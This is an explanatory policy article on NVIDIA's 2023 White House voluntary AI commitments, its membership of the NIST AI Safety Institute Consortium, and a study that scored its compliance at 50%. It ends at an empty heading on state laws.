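# NVIDIA's 2023 White House AI commitments and its membership of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

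## What did NVIDIA promise the White House in September 2023?

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. On 12 September 2023 it signed eight voluntary, non-binding commitments on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies. Five months later it joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil society bodies that the US standards agency NIST convened. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, but the commitments deal with AI models, so they apply to the smaller part of its business.

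NVIDIA began in 1993 as a maker of 3D graphics hardware for games. Its GPUs perform many calculations in parallel, which researchers later found neural networks need. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) said that over 40,000 companies used NVIDIA's platforms. The company also develops models, though it is less known for this. In March 2023, it announced that businesses could customise its generative models, which produce text, images or other content (NVIDIA, 2023). The NeMo service offered language models with 8 billion to 530 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and the Picasso service offered models for images, video and 3D objects. A third service, BioNeMo, gave drug developers models that predict protein structures and generate molecules, as NVIDIA explained to developers.

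The White House obtained its first set of commitments in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients brought in eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called the pledge "an important bridge to government action". It was drafting an executive order on AI and said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation.

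### The eight commitments

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023 begins with red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major public release of a new model "within scope", a limit that matters a great deal for NVIDIA. The testers would look at whether a model lowers the barrier to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps with hacking, can copy itself, or discriminates, and at what it can do with tools and physical systems.

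For NVIDIA, this would mean letting outside specialists attack a new language model before release. The item on weapons could also apply to BioNeMo. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that scientists had "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines, which then proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons.

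The second commitment, on information sharing, requires a company to establish or join a forum that develops shared safety standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines. The forum "can" also help members exchange information about emerging dangers and attempts to get around safeguards, but the commitment does not specify how much members must share. NVIDIA could meet the requirement to take part by joining a body such as the NIST consortium.

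The security commitments start with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Signatories promised to restrict access to staff who need it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. These promises apply only to unreleased weights, so for the models whose weights NVIDIA publishes, they would last only until publication.

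According to the White House, the July signatories had made the same promise, to release model weights only when they intended to and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS saw a "gaping hole" in it at the time. He pointed out that other people can remove the safeguards once the weights are released. Someone had posted an uncensored variant of Llama 2 a day after Meta released it.

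Under the fourth commitment, companies reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems. They can set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay people who find flaws in a company's software. The practical value for NVIDIA would depend on how it distributes a model. One repair protects every customer if the model runs on NVIDIA's own cloud service, but customers who have downloaded the model must each install the repair, and a careless public report may reach attackers before they do so. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, raised that problem about downloadable models in general.

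The fifth commitment covers AI-generated sound and images. Companies promised to develop watermarks (marks embedded in the output) or provenance data (a record of where a file came from), along with tools for checking whether their system made a piece of content. The commitment excludes text, so it applies to services like Picasso but not to NVIDIA's language models. In March 2023, six months before NVIDIA signed, it and Adobe said they would develop image models together using Content Credentials, Adobe's provenance system, so it is hard to attribute that work to the pledge.

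Public reporting is the sixth commitment, and the easiest for an outsider to check. For each significant new model within scope, a company must publish a report covering its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. NVIDIA already issued "model cards", short documents that accompany a model. Dally told senators that they describe where a model came from and what data went into it. A card with only that information would fall well short of the pledged report.

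The last two commitments are much looser. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety and privacy research, and protecting children. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this wording into yes-or-no tests in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found it exceptionally broad. For instance, nobody had specified what would count as adequate progress on privacy. The eighth is to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, along with training for students and workers and public understanding of AI. NVIDIA sells computing power for medical research and climate simulation, so it had commercial reasons to do much of this anyway.

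### Which models the pledge covered

Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting) apply only to models that are in scope. The White House defined that scope in one sentence, the scope clause, which it changed between July and September.

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied the model-specific commitments only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier models it named were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the promises covered only the next generation of models. If NVIDIA had signed that version, most of the pledge would not have applied to its new models unless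 they surpassed GPT-4.

The September clause changed the threshold from the industry's best model to the signatory's own, a much lower bar for a company behind the frontier. It covers a generative model only if, overall, it is "more powerful" than the "most advanced model produced by the company" up to that time. The clause still exempted every model NVIDIA had already built when it signed.

What came into scope afterwards depends on which model was NVIDIA's best in September 2023, and there are two candidates. The larger is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that NVIDIA built with Microsoft. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports state-of-the-art results for it on several language tests. NVIDIA was still offering a model of that size in March 2023, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed NeMo models of 8, 43 and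 530 billion parameters, according to AI Business' *Nvidia GTC ’23*. An NVIDIA announcement on the site TenLinks calls the largest Megatron 530B.

The other candidate is the 43-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA slides show that the company trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A smaller model can outperform a bigger one if it learns from more or better text, so the larger of the two was not necessarily the more advanced. On a strict reading, there is also a small doubt about whether a model that NVIDIA built with Microsoft counts as one "produced by the company".

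The White House never defined "more powerful" either, but the drafters must have had capability in mind rather than the number of parameters, because the July clause used GPT-4 for comparison and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Nemotron-4-340B, NVIDIA's flagship model of 2024, was almost certainly more capable than a model from early 2022 and therefore in scope. Wang and colleagues likewise scored each company on its flagship model, partly because the September clause refers to a company's "most advanced model". If the threshold had been the 530 billion parameters of the earlier model, the pledge would have excluded both Nemotron-4-340B and the much newer Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters according to NVIDIA.

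A less clear case is the new family of language models that NVIDIA announced on 15 November 2023, two months after the signing. *Introducing NVIDIA Nemotron-3 8B LLMs on the Model Catalog* (Manghnani, 2023) said that Microsoft's cloud would carry the models, which have 8 billion parameters each. NVIDIA called the base model "compact" and reported that it scored 54.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. It compared the chat version with other models of the same size, but did not compare the family with its own 43- or 530-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA could reasonably have treated these releases as outside the pledge's scope, in which case the pledge required no red-teaming or public report for them.

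The September clause is even less clear about image models, because it lacks the July clause's separate standard for image generation. NVIDIA makes language, image and biology models, and it is unclear how anyone would decide whether a new image generator is "overall" more powerful than a language model. On a strict reading, the watermarking promise might never apply to NVIDIA, though that is very unlikely to have been the intention.

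Other changes in the September text gave signatories more flexibility. The drafters made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. They also added that companies should examine the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In its announcement, NVIDIA described the pledge simply as the eight agreements the administration had released in July.

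### Chips, enforcement and the end date

September's preamble also contains a sentence that the July text lacked. It recognises that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI, and that how a company manages risk under each commitment depends on what its systems can do. The sentence seems meant to accommodate a more varied group, since the second cohort included a chipmaker, a data-labelling company and several sellers of business software. But the text does not say which responsibilities belong to which role.

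That omission is large for NVIDIA. None of the eight commitments deals specifically with selling chips, so NVIDIA did not promise to check who buys them, track where they go or refuse a customer. Wang and colleagues criticise the pledge for giving the same list to companies at different points in the AI supply chain, and they recommend commitments written for a particular company or layer. Their example is a company that has to secure model weights although it hardly develops models. For NVIDIA, the problem is instead that the list leaves out chips, the product through which it most influences AI.

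The pledge has no penalties, and Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* describes it as "not legally binding". The White House said that the companies would begin immediately, but it set no deadline for NVIDIA to finish anything and assigned no official to check. In July, Tim Fist of CNAS had asked for a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, especially on security, where measures that exist on paper may not stop a thief, but the September text did not add one. Apart from the reports on new models, companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done, so NVIDIA could keep a commitment without leaving any public trace.

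The pledge has no fixed end date. Companies "intend" their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify who decides when that has happened, whether a state law would be enough, or whether one commitment could lapse before the others. These gaps became important once legislatures began to pass AI laws.

### What NVIDIA told the Senate

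On the afternoon of the signing, Dally testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his written statement, he called the commitments "a solid start". Senator Amy Klobuchar asked what steps NVIDIA had taken towards responsible AI and what it planned to do next. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he listed existing practices: NeMo Guardrails (free software for blocking inappropriate prompts and responses), guidance on using models, model cards, and tests for bias and safety. He offered to supply a longer list but did not name anything that NVIDIA would start doing because it had signed.

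Dally also supported some licensing. In his written testimony, he said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need licences, as medicine, aviation and banking already do. When he spoke, he said they "could" need them "when necessary". In both versions, the licence would cover a use of AI. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a model that chooses a medical procedure needs close regulation, while one that controls a building's temperature does not. He thought it would be hard to regulate the creation of models, since even a very large one fits on a USB drive and developers could move abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who sat beside him, wanted the government to go further and license the most advanced models before their release, much as it certifies new aircraft.

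When the hearing turned to chips, Dally said that NVIDIA had to be "very careful about who we sell our technology to" and did not want anyone to use it for oppression. But he argued against treating chips as a chokepoint. He said that if foreign buyers could not get NVIDIA's products, they would buy someone else's, programmers would start writing software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead. Smith replied that a company should be ready to turn down sales on principle even if a competitor then makes them. Neither position appears in the commitments.

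In his best-known remark that day, Dally said that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable AI that escapes human control, is "science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs and can affect only what people connect to those outputs. Where a mistake could do grievous harm, he said, people should keep a human between the model and the harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, replied that science fiction tends to come true.

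The argument holds only while people know what a model can do and are careful about what they connect it to. Dally gave a reason to doubt the first condition in his written testimony, where he warned that future frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". The red-teaming commitment that NVIDIA endorsed the same day also has companies test whether their models can control physical systems or copy themselves.

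## What did joining the NIST consortium involve?

Joining meant signing a research agreement with NIST, which does not regulate companies. NIST opened the consortium to applicants on 2 November 2023, seven weeks after NVIDIA signed the White House commitments and three days after President Biden issued his executive order on AI. According to NIST's Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute could apply. Applicants wrote a letter of interest describing the role they wanted, their expertise and the products or services they would use. NIST chose among the complete letters, first come, first served. It did not ask about applicants' safety records, so membership was not an endorsement.

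In its call for participants, NIST (2023) asked for letters by 2 December 2023. It kept accepting them until 15 January 2024 and had received more than 600 by then, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February with just over 200 members. The launch list from NIST (2024) includes NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Mastercard, the New York Public Library and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

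NIST placed the consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, its new body for researching and testing advanced AI. The consortium was supposed to connect the institute's staff with outside experts. In the *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, NIST director Laurie Locascio called the consortium a "critical pillar" of the institute. NIST had announced the institute's leaders only the day before the briefing.

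### What members agreed to

Members had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal agency and an outside organisation. NIST did not mention a membership fee in its notice. It wanted contributions in kind: expertise in at least one of 17 areas, from red-teaming and fairness to economic analysis, as well as models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, and space for researchers and workshops. It set no minimum for any of these.

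NVIDIA probably agreed to more than the notice lists, because NIST put the intellectual property terms in a CRADA template that it gave only to qualifying applicants. But the notice did not require members to submit their own models for testing, delay releases or report accidents.

NIST gave the consortium nine broad tasks. Several overlapped with the White House commitments, such as developing guidance on red-teaming, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities and tools for authenticating digital content. Others were to provide testing environments, define the skills AI workers need and study how people make sense of AI. The ninth, developing guidance on how "AI actors along the lifecycle" depend on one another, is the most obviously relevant to a chipmaker. The White House commitments had left that question open.

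### What NVIDIA offered

NVIDIA said in *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* that it would take part in working groups. It also planned to use computing resources, its best practices for risk management and model transparency, and several of its open-source tools for safety, red-teaming and security. Joining such a forum was one of the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues later gave NVIDIA a point for it in their study.

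The offer is hard to measure because NVIDIA did not say how much computing power it would provide or whether NIST and the other members could use it. The word "leverage" could equally describe work on NVIDIA's own machines. The tools were already open source, so NIST could have used them even if NVIDIA had not joined. The $30 million in the announcement was for a separate programme, the National Science Foundation's pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which aims to widen access to AI research tools.

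NVIDIA was best placed to contribute computing power, because NIST wanted infrastructure and testing environments and few other members made the hardware for them.

### How the consortium changed after 2024

In early March 2025, under President Trump, NIST sent members a revised CRADA that changed the consortium's aims. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told its partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. B&T, citing Wired, reported that earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The revised agreement aimed to "reduce ideological biases" and left out work on tools for identifying misinformation.

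Part of this change is visible on NIST's website, where the page inviting new members listed 11 areas of expertise by October 2026, down from 17. NIST had removed safety, fairness, responsible AI, trustworthy AI and red-teaming, and added "security vulnerabilities". NVIDIA's offer of red-teaming tools therefore no longer matches a listed area, although it could probably come under security.

June 2025 slides by NIST (2025) set out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST and act as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".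 TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) covers that order.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems and works against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

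The consortium kept its original name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. By then it had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. The announcement did not mention CAISI, the institute's successor, so it is unclear whether the consortium still belongs under it. Work had apparently slowed or stopped before then, because NIST wrote in its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The joining page now describes the aim as a measurement science for super intelligence, but still uses the name NIST AI Consortium.

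NVIDIA still appears to be a member. NIST's online member list includes "NVIDIA Public Sector, Inc.", whereas the launch list had "NVIDIA". The longer name may simply be the one on the contract, since "Microsoft" has also become "Microsoft Corporation". Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NVIDIA's listing does not establish that it has signed the amendment.

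### What the working groups produced

NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop later reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the group had been doing. The current joining page does not include the promise of openness. NIST says there that it will make the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, available to members.

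At the launch, NIST said the consortium would contribute to guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking. In its 2026 announcement, NIST named one group from that earlier period, the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which it is restarting so that members can share methods for measuring AI in those fields.

NIST has planned five other groups:

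- The "zero drafts" group will write early versions of standards on AI testing, for private standards bodies to develop further.
- The annotation group will help build a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- The evaluation methods group will look for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- BENGAL, a joint effort with the intelligence research agency IARPA, will study problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with more confidence.
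- The documentation group will write standard templates for describing data sets, models and AI systems.

No public record shows NVIDIA in any of the consortium's groups. The documentation group would suit it best, since the company already issues model cards and offered its practices on transparency.

NIST also published its own guidance on testing AI during the same years. NIST's news page lists AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, which draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review. CAISI has also released a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system improves what a person can do, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Consortium members may well have attended the workshops or commented on drafts, but NIST does not describe any of these documents as the consortium's work in its summaries.

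There is also no public record of NVIDIA leading a working group, commenting on a consortium draft, or supplying a group with computing power or software. This is weak evidence that it did nothing, because NIST restricts what members can say. Under the amended CRADA, they may describe their role only in a fixed statement that they are collaborating with NIST on measurement science and that NIST does not endorse their products. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft first. It is unclear whether the original agreement was this strict, so these rules may not explain the lack of a record from the first two years. NIST should know who has represented NVIDIA, because it requires each CRADA to name everyone who takes part.

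Work with NIST can still lead to a public release. Scale AI, another member of the second cohort, released a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) said it was meant to help government agencies determine the risks of AI models in that field. Scale's partnership is with CAISSI, however, so the benchmark is not evidence of what the consortium has achieved.

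### Membership did not give testers access to models

NIST makes separate agreements with individual developers when it wants to test their unreleased models. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

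These agreements go much further than consortium membership. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators can test a model before its release and again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can examine dangerous capabilities more thoroughly. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. Microsoft and OpenAI are also on NIST's list of consortium members, so membership alone evidently did not provide this access.

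NVIDIA is not one of those five companies, and no similar agreement with it is public. This matters less than it would for a company that keeps all its weights private, because once NVIDIA publishes a model's weights, government testers can examine them without its help. CAISI has already evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But an agreement would allow testing before release, when NVIDIA could still fix the model or hold it back.

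NVIDIA may since have accepted some form of government review. In August 2026 it attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the attendees agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also listed NVIDIA among the participants and reported that the reviews would happen before launch. The administration kept the framework private, including the thresholds for which models it covers, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it applies to any NVIDIA model.

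Later that month, Trump met Jensen Huang and other executives and announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which asks companies to work with external auditors. TechSpot noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, so the commitment would not necessarily involve government testers.

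## How did NVIDIA score when researchers checked?

NVIDIA scored 50% in what appears to be the only study to test it against the whole pledge. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories: the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. NVIDIA earned 15 of 30 possible points, tying with Salesforce for eighth place. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%) and Apple last with 4 (13.3%).

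The study reports an average score of 53.3% overall and 44.6% for the second cohort. Averaging the individual scores it lists gives slightly lower figures, 52.5% and 42.9%. By either measure, NVIDIA scored a little below the overall average and above the average for the second cohort, in which only IBM scored higher, by one point. NVIDIA's score is the same in the September 2025 revision of the preprint and the conference version published that October.

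### How the scoring worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, or yes-or-no tests, each based on a phrase in the White House text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, nor did anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand, then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it found. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model, which for NVIDIA was Nemotron-4-340B.

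Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time when about half the answers are yes. Correcting for that gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate.

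The two scorers disagreed on an average of about seven indicators per company, so NVIDIA's one-point gap behind IBM means very little. Its ten-point gap behind OpenAI is probably real, though.

### NVIDIA's result by commitment

The table sets NVIDIA's points beside OpenAI's, with the study's reasons for NVIDIA's score.

| Commitment | NVIDIA | OpenAI | Reasons for NVIDIA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
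| Red-teaming | 2/3 | 3/3 | It had an internal red team and joined a public red-teaming event, but did not show enough testing for risks such as weapons and hacking |
| Information sharing | 1/4 | 4/4 | It belonged to the NIST consortium; there was no evidence that it shared non-public information about risks |
| Model weight security | 0/3 | 2/3 | It offered security services to clients but did not clearly say that it protected its own models in the same way |
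| Third-party reporting | 0/2 | 2/2 | There was no evidence of a bounty covering its AI systems |
| Watermarking | 4/4 | 4/4 | All four were default points, because its flagship model does not generate sound or images |
| Public reporting | 6/7 | 5/7 | Its documents lacked only safety evaluations for the most severe risks |
| Societal-risk research | 1/4 | 3/4 | NeMo Guardrails counted as safety research; there was no evidence on trust and safety teams, privacy or children |
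| Society's challenges | 1/3 | 2/3 | It had partnerships in healthcare and climate modelling, but its training for educators was too narrow |
| **Total** | **15/30** | **25/30** | |

Most of the gap between NVIDIA and OpenAI comes from the commitments on information sharing, weight security and third-party reporting, where NVIDIA earned one point out of nine and OpenAI earned eight. NVIDIA did badly on the last two, as did many other companies. According to the paper, eleven companies scored zero on weight security and eight scored zero on third-party reporting.

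Scores for information sharing depended a good deal on membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop the most advanced models. Members received one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers. NVIDIA was not a member. If it had joined, it would presumably have scored 17 out of 30, or 57%, without changing anything about its models.

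NVIDIA scored higher than OpenAI on public reporting. OpenAI lost points because it did not describe the limitations of its o1 model comprehensively or list the model's suitable uses, while NVIDIA's model cards for Nemotron-4-340B covered both. OpenAI had reported safety evaluations of severe risks and NVIDIA had published no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the scoring gives a list of suitable uses the same weight as a test of whether a model can help with weapons.

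### What the 15 points are made of

The researchers gave NVIDIA four of its 15 points by default because they judged that the watermarking indicators did not apply. Without those indicators, NVIDIA scores 11 out of 26, or 42%. This does not change its standing much, because half of the signatories received the same four points. IBM would fall to 46% and Cohere to 35%.

It is doubtful that NVIDIA should have received the default points. The researchers reasoned that its flagship model does not generate sound or images, but NVIDIA also offered image models through Picasso. They scored OpenAI partly on a tool for detecting images from DALL-E 3, even though the flagship they had chosen was o1, a language model. If they had treated NVIDIA the same way, Picasso could have earned anything from zero to four points, putting NVIDIA's total between 37% and 50%. One could still defend the default by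 arguing that Picasso may have fallen outside the scope clause, but the researchers do not make that argument.

The fourth watermarking indicator is whether a company works with others on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content. A company can do this regardless of what its own models produce. NVIDIA had announced work with Adobe on Content Credentials before it signed, and according to the study, it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on identifying AI-generated images, so it might have earned this point properly.

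NVIDIA earned another of the 30 available points for joining the NIST consortium, as did the other 15 companies. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for membership. They found no sign that the consortium gave its members sensitive information about risks, or that companies used it to give the government information that was not public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through their separate testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. NVIDIA's contributions to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource did not count either.

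Three more points reward things NVIDIA had done in 2023 before it signed:

- It had introduced its internal AI red team in a blog post that June.
- It took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which was held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August.
- It had released NeMo Guardrails in April.

The study's search query covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed, so the results could include work that predated the pledge. This is a reasonable way to check whether a company's practices match the pledge, but it cannot show whether the pledge changed them.

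The DEF CON point is also weak because NVIDIA promised external red-teaming for every major release within scope, and an event in August 2023 cannot have tested a model that NVIDIA released in 2024. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI received the same point for taking part. IBM had paid an outside company to test its flagship model but did not receive the point because it gave too little detail about how the testing worked.

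The remaining seven points come from 2024. Six are for the documents released with Nemotron-4-340B, and one is for the partnerships in healthcare and climate modelling. The documents are the best evidence that NVIDIA did something it had promised, although it was already publishing model cards before the pledge. The partnership point looks generous because the study's criteria require work driven by public benefit, not commercial gain. Amazon lost the same point because its services for drug development and energy use were commercial, and NVIDIA sells computing power for the same kinds of work.

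A stricter scorer who also removed the DEF CON and partnership points would give NVIDIA 9 out of 26, or 35%. Some of the zeros are also debatable. NVIDIA received no point for education because its certification for educators was not aimed at workers or the wider public, yet the study also cited an NVIDIA post about a plan to train students and educators in California.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not establish that NVIDIA broke a promise. For about half of NVIDIA's 15 zeros, they found nothing relevant. For the rest, they found something but judged it insufficient, as with the security services NVIDIA offered to clients.

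Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that companies control their own scores because they decide what to publish. This also means that the score measures disclosure as much as conduct.

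NVIDIA's one zero under public reporting is therefore the closest to a broken promise, and even that is uncertain. Companies that made the pledge agreed to report the safety evaluations they had "conducted", including those on dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them. If NVIDIA never tested Nemotron-4-340B for help with weapons, it had no results to report, and the failure would be one of red-teaming rather than reporting. If it did, it may have had good reason to withhold the results.

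Secrecy is easier to justify for weight security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. The researchers accept this but point out that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed an insider risk programme, and OpenAI had described a system for controlling access to its weights. NVIDIA could probably have disclosed as much without making its models less secure.

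The zeros on weight security are also odd, because by the end of 2024 NVIDIA had already published the weights of Nemotron-4-340B, the model on which the study scored it. The promise no longer covered that model, but NVIDIA had to protect it before its release and presumably had others in development that the promise did cover.

The researchers also seem to have been undecided about how to score companies to which this commitment hardly applies. The detailed scores in their preprint give Palantir three default points for weight security because it is not a frontier developer, but the published paper lists it among the companies that scored 0%. The published paper also gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and Palantir's three points account exactly for the difference.

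### One list for 16 different companies

The study applied the same 30 indicators to every company, although the White House text allows for different roles. The indicators leave out chips because the pledge does, so NVIDIA's 50% score reflects only its work as a model developer.

Wang and colleagues blame the pledge for much of this, and their three recommendations are for the people who write such commitments. The first is to state precisely what a company must achieve and what evidence would be enough. The second is to tailor commitments to each company, as the White House did in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

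The third recommendation is to make commitments publicly verifiable, for instance by having each company publish a report six months after signing. The report should show whether the company did anything it would not have done anyway. That would have been the most useful information about NVIDIA, because so much of its score comes from earlier work.

### Other assessments of the pledge

Most other reviews left NVIDIA out. In July 2024, the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, that review found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting or public reporting. NVIDIA's scores follow a broadly similar pattern, except that it did well on public reporting and earned its watermarking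 points by default.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* covered the same anniversary but did not discuss NVIDIA. It reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for third-party reporting because they considered such problems included. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment was so vague that a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies".

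Adam Jones's *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* covers both the American and the British commitments. It separates cybersecurity vulnerabilities from model vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data and bias. A company can handle the first kind well and have no way for outsiders to report the second. NVIDIA's chips and software need ordinary security fixes anyway, but a good process for those would not have earned it a point, because the study required a bounty to cover AI systems.

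METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists NVIDIA as one of twelve companies that have published such a policy, but it compares the policies and does not score any company on the 2023 pledge. Wang and colleagues do not cite NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which requires an independent committee to approve work at its highest risk level.

NVIDIA could have made all of these assessments easier by explaining how it was keeping its promises. Wang and colleagues list the seven original signatories and Salesforce, but not NVIDIA, as companies that had published material or otherwise discussed their conduct in relation to the commitments. They praise Anthropic's page, which matches each commitment to specific actions, but disagree with some of the other accounts. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI, and it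 received the same score as NVIDIA.

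## Do the pledges still apply, and what has NVIDIA done under them since 2024?

The White House pledge probably still applies to NVIDIA, although nobody enforces it. After the November 2024 election, an NVIDIA spokesperson told FedScoop that the company's position had not changed. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments "were not undone". The order had directed federal agencies, so rescinding it did not have to end promises the companies had made themselves.

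NVIDIA has not mentioned the pledge since then in its main safety documents, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* and the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the language model it released in June 2026. Readers have to compare those documents with the White House text to judge whether NVIDIA has kept its promises.

### State laws and the expiry clause

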